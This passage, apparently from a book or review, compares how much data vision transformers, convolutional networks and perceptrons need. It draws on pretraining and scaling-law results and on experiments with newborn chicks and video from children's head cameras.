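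The first part is ordinary attention, which depends on what the patches contain, and the second depends only on position. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. $\delta_{ij}$ is the step from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $\Delta$ is the step at which this attention head's positional weight is largest, for example one patch to the left. With $\alpha=1$, a patch next to the one at step $\Delta$ gets 37% as much positional weight. Nine heads with nine different values of $\Delta$ cover a 3 by 3 block of patches, as a small convolutional filter would.

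The gate $g$ sets how much each part counts. Every head starts with $\lambda=1$, which gives position 73% of the weight. Training can change $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, so the bias is soft. In the trained model, heads in the later layers had largely lost their bias towards neighbours, while some in the early layers kept it.

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained ConViT and a comparable standard transformer, DeiT, on different fractions of ImageNet. They made more passes through the smaller fractions so that every network received the same total number of image presentations.

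| Share of ImageNet | Training images (approximate) | Standard transformer | ConViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64,000 | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 128,000 | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 384,000 | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 79.9% | 81.4% |

The gain shrinks from 13 points with the smallest training set to 1.5 with the largest. ConViT trained on 64,000 photographs was about as accurate as the standard transformer trained on 128,000, so at that size the built-in preference for locality helped about as much as doubling the data. ConViT also had more weights, about 27 million compared with 22 million, which may account for a little of the difference.

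A factor of two is far less than the factor of at least 50 that Lahoti and colleagues' bounds suggest for locality. But the standard transformer is a much stronger baseline than the fully connected network in their proof, because it already has weight sharing and, within each patch, some locality. Photographs also contain many clues to an object, whereas the task in the proof has a single pattern hidden in noise.

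Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter kept the transformer's design and changed only its starting weights. In 2023 they noticed that in trained transformers, the product of the query and key matrices often resembles the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so they started new networks with this pattern. The attention score between two patches is then roughly the similarity of their vectors. With similar position embeddings for nearby patches, each patch starts out attending mostly to itself and its neighbours. This simple change raised accuracy by more than 4 points on ImageNet and more than 5 on CIFAR-10.

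Jianqiao Zheng, Xueqian Li and Simon Lucey based their method on convolutional networks instead. They had found that a convolutional network can do nearly as well with random "impulse" filters as with learned ones. An impulse filter has a single non-zero weight, so it only shifts the image by a step or so. In 2024 they set a transformer's initial query and key weights so that each head attended to one neighbour at a random offset, which improved results on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They argue that the apparent architectural bias of a convolutional network can serve as an initial setting in a transformer, which training can still override when data are plentiful.

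IBiT, a design from 2025, multiplies the attention weights by masks that make attention behave more like convolution. The network can adjust the masks as it learns. This helps on small datasets for the same reason that ConViT's gate does.

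## Pretraining as a replacement for built-in structure

ConViT's built-in preference for neighbouring patches helped about as much as doubling the number of photographs when they were scarce, but very little when they were plentiful. Engineers with large collections of images usually leave such preferences out and rely on pretraining. They train a network on one large collection, then fine-tune it by training it for a shorter time on the task they care about. The network starts that task with useful weights, much as an animal starts seeing with innate filters, but it has learned those weights from other images.

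### The crossover of 2020

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how many images a vision transformer needs to catch up with a convolutional network. They pretrained networks of both kinds on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet, or on JFT, a private Google collection, then fine-tuned and tested each network on ImageNet.

| Pretraining images | Base transformer (86 million weights) | Large transformer (307 million weights) |
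|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When pretrained on 1.3 million images, convolutional ResNets beat both transformers, and the Large transformer did worse than the Base one. The transformers overtook the ResNets when pretrained on the larger datasets. In a second experiment, which used random subsets of JFT with the same training settings, a small transformer was far behind a ResNet-50 of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but ahead of it when trained on 90 million.

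On the full JFT collection, the transformers also needed less computation than the ResNets. The Large transformer reached 87.1% with 1,567 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), while a ResNet needed 3,306 to reach 87.2%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before a transformer does. In small networks, this convolutional front end saved more than half the computation. A small hybrid reached 84.9% with 106 exaFLOPs, while a pure transformer used 224 to reach 84.2%. The front end saved nothing in the largest networks, where a hybrid and a pure transformer both reached 87.1% with almost equal computation.

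### What closed the gap

Much of the transformers' weakness on ImageNet came from how people trained them in 2020. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the same Base transformer on ImageNet alone with a new recipe, called DeiT, and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. Pretraining on 303 million photographs had raised it to 84.2%, so DeiT achieved over four-fifths of that gain without extra photographs.

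Augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image, accounted for much of the improvement. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. At a lower image resolution, removing both methods reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 75.8%. As with mirrored copies, engineers use these alterations to add their own knowledge to the training data. Weight sharing builds part of that knowledge into a convolutional network from the start.

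DeiT also used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher). The student minimises

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(p,y_t),$$

where $p$ is its list of predicted probabilities, $y$ the correct label and $y_t$ the teacher's answer. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is large when the student gives the answer a low probability. A teacher can correct misleading labels. If a random crop has removed the cat from a photograph, the label is still "cat", but a teacher looking at the same crop may answer "fence".

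Convolutional networks were better teachers than a transformer. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with only 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits the convolutional network's inductive bias. A teacher with a different design may also make different mistakes, so that its outputs give the student more new information. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

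Convolutional networks improved as well. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined changes that others had tried separately into an updated convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which competed well with the Swin Transformer. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Transformers pretrained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection had reached 90.2% and 90.3%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that training them would take 120,000 and 130,000 core hours on the same chips. The small differences in computation mean little, because these are comparisons with published results and the convolutional networks suited that chip particularly well. But the result removes the main evidence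 that convolution holds a network back when data are plentiful.

The next table compares three kinds of network at different scales. The convolutional network and the transformer in the first two rows are about the same size and were trained similarly. The fully connected networks come from a separate study that used images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training images | Test | Convolutional | Transformer | Fully connected |
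|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 75.4% |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet | 82.9% | 81.8% | 31.7% |
| 3 to 4 billion, then ImageNet | ImageNet | 90.4% | 90.2–90.5% | – |

With good training, the transformer is only half a point behind on 50,000 photographs. To reach this result, Touvron and colleagues trained it for up to 7,200 passes through heavily altered copies of those photographs, or about 360 million presentations. The transformer also keeps some built-in structure, since it shares weights and processes whole patches, and a network that does neither is far behind.

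### Networks with no visual structure

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) asked whether enough data could make up for the lack of built-in visual structure. They pretrained multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, on about 12 million photographs from the larger version of ImageNet.

Pretraining raised the perceptron's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.4% to 94.2%. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 93.2% after training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images alone. The perceptron matched it after seeing 240 times as many photographs. On ImageNet, pretraining raised the perceptron's accuracy only from 31.7% to 43.3%, far below the ResNet's 69.7%, although the ResNet had the advantage of full-size images.

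When Bachmann and colleagues averaged the perceptron's answers over 100 random crops of each test image, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 43.3% to 51.5%. They suspect that part of the network's remaining weakness is with objects away from the centre. A convolutional network has less trouble with these because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

Augmentation mattered even more than the number of photographs. A perceptron pretrained on 12 million unaltered photographs reached 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar one trained from random weights on altered copies of CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images reached 75.4%. With augmentation, the perceptrons also learned more localised filters. They evidently learned something about the layout of images from the altered copies that they did not learn from the unaltered photographs.

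In these experiments, the part of the error that more data could remove fell roughly as $N^{-0.35}$, where $N$ is the number of pretraining images. Halving it takes $2^{1/0.35}$, or about seven times as many images. Bachmann and colleagues also calculated that the best way to use 100 times as much computation is to train a perceptron with about five times as many weights on about 20 times as many images. Earlier work on language transformers had recommended increasing both weights and data about tenfold. A network with less suitable structure needs to use more of its computation to train on additional data.

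Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Their CIFAR results support this, but on ImageNet the perceptron was still well behind.

### Robots, hospitals and the current encoders

Many engineers now start from an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features for other tasks. The best-known self-supervised encoders are transformers. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.7 billion images without labels. Its developers distilled it into smaller transformers and ConvNeXt networks, so teams that prefer convolutional networks can also benefit from a transformer's pretraining. Smith and colleagues note that one practical advantage of transformers is that similar components can process images and text. The popularity of transformers therefore doesn't prove that they learn better from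 images.

Robotics still offers a strong case for built-in structure, because people have to collect many of the demonstrations by hand. In *X-Distill*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a large DINOv2 transformer to teach a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs. They then fine-tuned the ResNet to control simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task. Over 34 tasks, the ResNet succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 66% for a small pretrained DINOv2 transformer and 64% for a ResNet with no pretraining.

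To test the effect of architecture, Shao and colleagues used the same teacher to train a transformer student with as many weights as the ResNet. On 29 of the tasks, the ResNet student succeeded 91% of the time and the transformer 57%. They attribute the difference to the advantage of convolution when data are scarce. However, both students had first trained on 1.3 million photographs, and the transformer may already have been worse before it trained on any robot data. A convolutional student eight times larger also did slightly worse than the ResNet, so small size helped too.

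The advantage carried over to a real robot arm. With 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, the distilled ResNet succeeded in 76% of 86 trials, the untrained ResNet in 42% and the small DINOv2 in 31%. π0, a much larger model with extensive robot training, succeeded in 27%. Pretraining and convolution together therefore worked better than either alone.

On medical images, how transformers compare with convolutional networks depends on the pretraining. Christos Matsoukas and colleagues reported in 2021 that convolutional networks did better when both started from random weights. After pretraining on ImageNet with labels, the two were about equal, and after self-supervised pretraining the transformers were ahead. But in 2019, Maithra Raghu and colleagues had found that pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs brought little improvement on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and that small,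 simple convolutional networks could match the standard large ones.

### Pretraining as a saving in data

To compare pretraining with built-in structure, it helps to express both as a number of training examples saved. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this for language models that learned to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, while others had first learned from ordinary text. The researchers defined the effective data transferred, $D_T$, as the extra Python that a model without pretraining would need to do equally well. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

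$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of weights in the model. For pretraining on text, $k=19{,}000$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python,

$$D_T\approx19{,}000\times9.7\times774\approx142\ \text{million characters}.$$

Pretraining is then equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues read about 1,000 times off their graph for the same case, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

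Pretraining saved a large amount of Python data but required far more text. The models had pretrained on 24 billion characters of text, so about 170 characters of text replaced one character of Python. More relevant pretraining data saves more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, the formula gives a saving of about 545 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as with text alone.

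The benefit also shrinks as fine-tuning data increase. When the amount of Python rose from 300,000 characters to 3 million, the multiplier fell from 475 to about 72. With a great deal of Python, pretraining made small models worse. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have become hard to change.

Other formulas describe the limits of pretraining more directly. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a language model's error with

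$$L=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ the error that no amount of data can remove. The transfer gap $G$ is what remains in the brackets after unlimited pretraining, and it is large when the two kinds of data have little in common. If pretraining halves the value in the brackets and $\beta$ is 0.25, it is worth $2^{1/0.25}=16$ times as much fine-tuning data.

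These formulas describe text and code, and their coefficients do not apply to photographs. The closest counterparts in vision predict error without converting it into effective data. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) relates the error on real images to the number of computer-generated images used for pretraining. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained small vision transformers on different fractions of their pretraining and fine-tuning collections and fitted

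$$\text{error}=E+a\,p^{-r}+b\,N^{-s}+c\,f^{-t}.$$

The last three terms are the contributions of pretraining data $p$, model size $N$ and fine-tuning data $f$. $E$ is again the irreducible error, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the experiments, pretraining data had the largest effect and fine-tuning data the smallest.

Because the contributions add up, this formula implies that extra pretraining reduces the error by the same amount regardless of the number of fine-tuning images. But Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining shrinks with more fine-tuning data. The formula also gives an infinite error when $p$ is zero, so it can't be used to compare pretraining with no pretraining.

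In 2018, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár trained networks to find objects in photographs. Some were first pretrained on over a million ImageNet photographs, and the rest were given more time to learn the task instead. With 10,000 photographs for the final task, the two kinds did about equally well, so pretraining was useful for saving time. With 1,000, the pretrained network scored 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other scored 3.5, so pretraining was necessary to make good use of the data.

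*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why larger pretrained models need fewer examples to learn a new task. Earlier theories explained this only in part.

### One picture or a million fractals

Pretraining on millions of photographs teaches all of a network's layers, but the early ones need far fewer. In 2020, Yuki Asano, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi trained AlexNet on a single picture. They cut it into a very large number of crops, which they rotated, rescaled and recoloured, and trained the network on them with three self-supervised methods. In one method, the network learns to recognise how far each crop has been rotated.

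The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear readout on each layer to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. For the first few layers, training on one picture worked about as well as training on all of ImageNet with its labels. For deeper layers, it worked much worse, and even training on millions of unlabelled photographs did not match labelled training.

The single picture replaced all of ImageNet at the first layer, where training on ImageNet makes the least difference and one kind of training has little room to beat another. A readout of AlexNet's first layer scores 19.3% after training with labels and 11.6% with random weights. At the fifth layer, the scores are 50.5% and 14.1%.

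A single picture gives a small filter a lot of data. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains about 980,000 overlapping patches of 11 by 11 pixels, and weight sharing lets every filter learn from all of them. A patch of cortex doesn't share weights with other patches, so it would need many eye movements to sample the same picture as thoroughly.

Even one natural image may be unnecessary. Also in 2020, Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues introduced FractalDB, a collection of pictures drawn by a formula. To draw a fractal, a computer starts with a point $x_0$ and repeatedly moves it by

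$$x_{n+1}=A_i\,x_n+b_i,$$

choosing $i$ at random each time from a short list. Each matrix $A_i$ shrinks, turns or stretches the position, and $b_i$ shifts it. After many steps, the visited points form a pattern with similar shapes at different sizes, like a fern. Each list of matrices and shifts defines one category, and small changes to the numbers produce different members of it. A network learns to name the category, so the labels cost nothing.

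Kataoka and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on 10 million such pictures and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 87.6% without pretraining and 96.8% after pretraining on ImageNet. In 2021, Kodai Nakashima and colleagues did the same with a small DeiT transformer and reached 97.6%, compared with 98.0% after ImageNet pretraining. For this task, fractals could replace nearly everything the transformer gained from ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 has only ten broad categories, and the networks still had 50,000 real photographs to learn them from. Like simulated retinal waves, the fractals prepared the networks to learn about objects but did not replace the photographs of those objects.

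### Brackets before photographs

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer a warm-up without images, using sequences of nested brackets of 64 types, such as "( [ ] )". They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to fill them in, which requires keeping track of which brackets are still open. They bypassed the part of the network that reads image patches and gave each symbol a fixed random vector instead. After the warm-up, they threw these vectors away and trained the whole network on photographs in the usual way.

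The warm-up used 1% as many examples as the later training and raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. A network with the warm-up could match the original accuracy with 28% fewer image presentations. In the terms Hernandez and colleagues use, the warm-up multiplied the image data by $1/0.72$, or about 1.4.

This saving is measured in image presentations. The full training showed the network 1.3 million photographs 300 times each, for a total of about 385 million presentations. Pretraining on 3.8 million bracket sequences saved 108 million of these, or about 84 of the 300 passes through ImageNet. The result does not show that the network could do without 28% of the photographs.

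Several control experiments on CIFAR-100 tested where the benefit came from.

| Preparation before training on photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| Brackets that may cross, as in "( [ ) ]" | 70.1% |
| A sequence followed by an exact copy | 66.4% |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.2% |
| Nested brackets, then weights shuffled within each layer | 69.5% |
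| Nested brackets, first four layers kept | 68.9% |
| Nested brackets, middle four layers kept | 70.2% |
| Nested brackets, last four layers kept | 71.7% |

Shuffling the brackets removed the benefit, so the network must have learned from their order and not just from how often each occurred. Shuffling the weights after pretraining left 1 point of the 3.5-point gain, which suggests that this part came from the general size of the weights and the rest from their arrangement.

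Shinnick and colleagues attribute the benefit to hierarchical structure. They also class the copied sequences as the simplest of the three languages, but in the standard theory of formal grammars, copying requires a more complex grammar than nesting. Grammatical complexity therefore cannot explain the results, though nesting itself still might.

Keeping only the last four layers preserved nearly all of the gain, while the first four contributed no more than the variation between training runs. Brackets seem to prepare the later layers to combine information and leave the early filters to be learned from photographs. A single image, by contrast, can provide the early filters but not the later layers. In the terms used earlier, the warm-up resembles innate machinery more than innate content. Nobody has yet shown what the later layers reuse when they process an image.

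The brackets also beat a fractal warm-up of the same length, which lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 64.6%. But this comparison put the fractals at a disadvantage, because the researchers reset the layer that reads image patches, where a network would store much of what it learns about edges from fractals. When they kept that layer, the fractal result rose to 67.4%. On STL-10, another small image collection, the fractal warm-up reached 65.6%, close to the 66.5% with brackets. The warm-up was also much shorter than the training for which Kataoka and colleagues had designed their fractals.

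### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and systems that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computation became cheaper. Sutton therefore recommended building in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

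In Sutton's example from vision, deep networks that keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors. Convolution was therefore part of the approach that succeeded. When vision transformers overtook ResNets a year later, extending the lesson to convolution seemed natural.

Smith and colleagues write that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because the amounts of data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. This supports Sutton's view of what drives advances, but not the claim that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress, since the networks with more of it did equally well even after training on 4 billion images.

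The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, pointing out that people had designed convolutional networks to handle shifts in an image. He argued that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into choosing the architecture and preparing the data. DeiT, for example, has less built-in structure than a ResNet, but it loses much of its accuracy when trained without the engineers' altered photographs or additional images.

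In another reply, the machine learning researcher Max Welling accepted that a system with enough data needs little human knowledge but argued that it needs more when data are scarce. The robot experiments fit this view. The amount of data needed depends on which structure the network lacks. A transformer no longer needed a convolutional network's locality after training on tens of millions of photographs, or far fewer with good augmentation. A perceptron, which also lacks weight sharing, was still far behind on ImageNet after training on 12 million.

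Not every restriction is useful when resources are scarce. A standard transformer, for example, must alternate between attention and small networks that process each patch separately. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* tested a design that merges the two. The merged design did significantly better in small models, but the difference nearly disappeared in large ones. The experiment varied model size, not the amount of data, but it shows that a badly chosen restriction can be most harmful when resources are most limited.

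An animal needs to see long before it could view 4 billion images, and a child sees far less variety than a web-scale collection contains. Networks trained on children's video also face this limit on variety. But an animal's innate structure can still be consistent with Sutton's argument, because he named search as one of the two methods that make the best use of computation. Evolution is a search that has run for hundreds of millions of years, and it may have produced innate edge detectors.

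## Networks trained on what chicks and children see

A child who learns to recognise cats from a few examples starts with different structure from a network trained on ImageNet, and also sees different things. The network's photographs cover 1,000 kinds of object, while the child sees the same few rooms from many angles, often blurred by its own movement. If the child needs fewer examples, the cause could be the starting structure, the input or both.

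Researchers can separate the contributions of built-in structure and visual experience by training a network on the images an animal saw. If the network learns what the animal learned, those images were enough for a learner with the network's built-in structure. If it fails, either the network lacks something it needs or the recorded images left out something the animal used.

### How much a child sees

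In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) assume that a young child is awake for about 10 hours a day. That gives about 3,650 hours of visual experience a year, though somewhat less in the first year because newborns sleep more.

The number of bytes in an hour of visual experience depends on what is counted. Aw and colleagues trained their networks on video frames of 256 by 256 pixels, stored at 30 frames per second. At one byte for each of a pixel's three colour values, a frame takes 196,608 bytes and an hour takes about 21 gigabytes. Another option is to count what the optic nerves carry. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second.

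| What is counted | Per hour | In 3,650 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video, 256 by 256 pixels | 21 gigabytes | 78 terabytes |
| Signals in both optic nerves | 9 gigabytes | 33 terabytes |
| Video compressed to 1 megabit per second | 0.45 gigabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
| Separate glances, at three per second | 10,800 images | 39 million images |

The first figure depends heavily on resolution. Uncompressed video from a modern 4K camera would take 127 times as many bytes. Compression removes most of those bytes, because each frame is nearly the same as the one before.

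If each glance counts as one image, a child sees as many images in about 12 days as ImageNet contains. By the age of four, a child has had nearly 160 million glances, about a tenth of the number of images in DINOv3's training set. A child therefore sees many images, but most of them show the same home, people and toys. Whether children learn from "little data" depends on whether one counts the images or the number of different things they show.

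### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers cannot control everything a baby sees, but they can control what a chick sees, because a chick can walk on its first day and grow up without a parent. In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and stay close to it.

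In the second week, the chick's object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. Wood scored a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with its own object. The test used 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chick. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar range and 69% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing pixels would not have been enough, because turning one of these objects can change its image more than replacing it with the other object.

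For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick with a camera in its head walked to random places while looking at the object, then stopped and turned its head in random directions. The camera recorded 10 images a second, each 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers collected 80,000 images, or about 2.2 hours of looking, for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks.

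They used these images to train vision transformers without labels. As in Ligeralde and colleagues' experiment with retinal waves, the training rewarded similar outputs for images close together in time, here within 300 milliseconds. For the image at time $t$, with output $z_t$, the error was

$$L_t=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne t}e^{s(z_t,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures how similar two outputs are and $\tau=0.5$. Suppose there are only four other images, the next two in time and two from other moments. If all four are equally similar to the first image, the error is 0.69. If the next two have a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, it falls to 0.18. Reducing this error teaches the network to ignore small changes of viewpoint.

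The transformers had one, three, six or nine layers, and between 6 and 59 million weights. The researchers froze each one and trained a linear readout on its features to tell the two objects apart. After 80,000 images, all four sizes did at least as well as the chicks. The three larger ones performed about equally, and the smallest did worse. The researchers also tried 0, 1,250 and 10,000 images. Results improved with more images, and at almost the same rate for the three larger sizes, so larger transformers did not need more images for this task.

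Convolutional networks trained with the same objective did 7.3% better than the transformers. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks' built-in spatial structure may explain this, but the two kinds of network also differed in other ways.

The transformer's training images matched the chicks' surroundings, but the amount of practice differed. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick could learn from 430,000 images on its first day, assuming it sleeps half the time and its brain updates its connections every 100 milliseconds. That is over five times as many images as the transformer had. But the transformer went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, compared with about 3 million for a chick in a week at the estimated rate.

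### Did the transformers match the chicks?

Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers are not more "data hungry" than newborn visual systems. The comparison depends on the readout, which was given training that no chick received. The transformer was trained on one object from one viewpoint range, but the readout was trained on 11,000 labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges and tested on the twelfth.

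In a harder test, the readout was trained on objects seen from one viewpoint range and tested on the same objects from the other 11. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks. This is much better evidence that their features tolerate changes of viewpoint, although the readout was given labelled images of the unfamiliar object.

A third test, the one most like the chicks' own, used no labels. The researchers attached a decoder to the frozen transformer and trained it to reconstruct images of the imprinted object. They then showed the system both objects and counted a trial as correct if it reconstructed the imprinted one with less error. The system was correct in 62.1% of 576 trials, well above chance but about 8 points below the chicks' average of about 70% over all 12 ranges.

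In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks with random weights, using the generous readout trained on 11 viewpoint ranges. A 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network 76.1%. The deeper network scored higher than the chicks even though its weights were never trained on images from the chamber, so matching the chicks' score with this readout is weak evidence that a network has learned from the chick's experience.

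The 10-layer network's score rose from 60.1% to 88.9% after training with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give similar outputs to altered copies of an image. The 34-layer network gained only 4.2 points. Depth and learning could partly replace each other, and the 10-layer network finished ahead despite starting with a lower score. It stopped improving at about 20,000 images. Networks trained without backpropagation also learned the task, which matters because the brain probably cannot send precise error signals back through all its layers.

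Chicks and networks can get the same average score by solving a task in different ways, so the 2024 study also compared which viewpoints were easy or hard for each. Networks that learned from the order of images in time tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which supports the learning account better than equal averages would.

The experiments show that general learning can produce this ability, but not that chicks acquire it that way. The programmers also built some of the chick's innate behaviour into the simulation. They made the simulated chick keep looking at the object, which a real chick does because it imprints.

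### Chicks that disagree with the networks

Artificial agents have done much worse than chicks when they had to collect their own images. The agents in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) moved through a virtual chamber and learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to get more reward. They developed a rudimentary form of imprinting, but only 5% of them came to recognise their object from new viewpoints, compared with 87% of the chicks. They may have failed because of how they explored, how they learned to see or how they connected the two. Passive training removes the first and last of these possible causes.

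*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with ordinary virtual objects learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains*, ran the same comparison on neural networks. Transformers failed with line drawings, as the chicks did, but convolutional networks trained with the same time-based objective succeeded. Convolution also helped the networks learn from ordinary objects, so an architecture can improve learning and still be a poorer model of the animal.

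The strongest evidence against a purely learned account of chick vision comes from the same laboratory, working with Tomer Ullman and Elizabeth Spelke. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another. The chicks still behaved as though hidden objects continued to exist. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which an object disappeared behind one screen and reappeared from behind another without crossing the space between them. They searched for hidden objects in the same way as chicks raised with normal events. Similarly, Hershberger's chicks responded to shading as though light came from above, even though they had been raised with light from below.

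A learner that simply adapts to its input should have learned that objects teleport. Either chicks expect objects to persist before they have seen any, or their learning system can hardly acquire the opposite expectation. View-invariant recognition and object permanence can therefore have different origins in the same animal.

The laboratory still favours general learning as the explanation for shape perception. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, networks learned about shape from recordings of what human adults and newborn chicks see. The researchers removed different kinds of experience and found that the learning depended on varied views linked in time. They also credit the eye, because the way it samples a scene adds variety to the images. In an abstract for a talk in March 2026, Samantha Wood describes the combination as "flexible, domain-general neural networks with structured,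 domain-optimized bodies." On this view, a good deal of structure is still innate, but much of it is in the animal's body and behaviour.

### Cameras on children's heads

Researchers record what children see using small head-mounted cameras. Two collections have supplied most of the training data. SAYCam contains about 400 hours of video from three children, and the more recent BabyView contains over 800 hours from more than 30 children.

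In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained vision transformers and convolutional networks without labels on about 200 hours of SAYCam video from one child, recorded over two years. Across a range of visual tasks, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, and video from the other two children in SAYCam gave similar results. Other networks, trained to fill in missing parts of images, got an object's outline and colour about right but not its details.

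Orhan and Lake describe this as learning without strong inductive biases. Their transformers had no built-in knowledge of objects or categories, but they still shared weights across the image, and the training used engineered alterations of each frame. The result is good evidence against the need for innate visual content, but much weaker evidence about the need for innate machinery.

Two hundred hours is about 20 days of waking life, so the 30% gap to the ImageNet network might close with more video. Estimates of how much more vary. In 2021, Orhan extrapolated from the self-supervised methods of the time and estimated that matching human object recognition would take about a million years of natural visual experience. In 2023, Orhan estimated that 20,000 hours could be enough if the network had 2.5 billion weights and received images of 952 by 952 pixels. The main difference is that the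 later estimate increased the size of the network, the images and the data set together. Because the extrapolation is so sensitive to these assumptions, it cannot show whether children need an innate head start.

Learning words from the same kind of video is harder. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child and transcripts of the speech around the child. The network learned to give similar outputs for a frame and the words spoken at that moment. Given a word and four frames from the child's video, it chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs of objects against a plain background, its accuracy fell to about 35%. The network had learned what some words refer to, but much of its knowledge was specific to that child's home.

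Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, found worse results with far more video. They trained two kinds of network on similar amounts of material from four sources. The contrastive network learned to match images with words, and the generative one learned to produce words for an image. The test used vocabulary from each network's own training material, and guessing would score 50%. The researchers also scored how well words and images matched in each source, on a scale from 0 (no better than random pairs) to 1.

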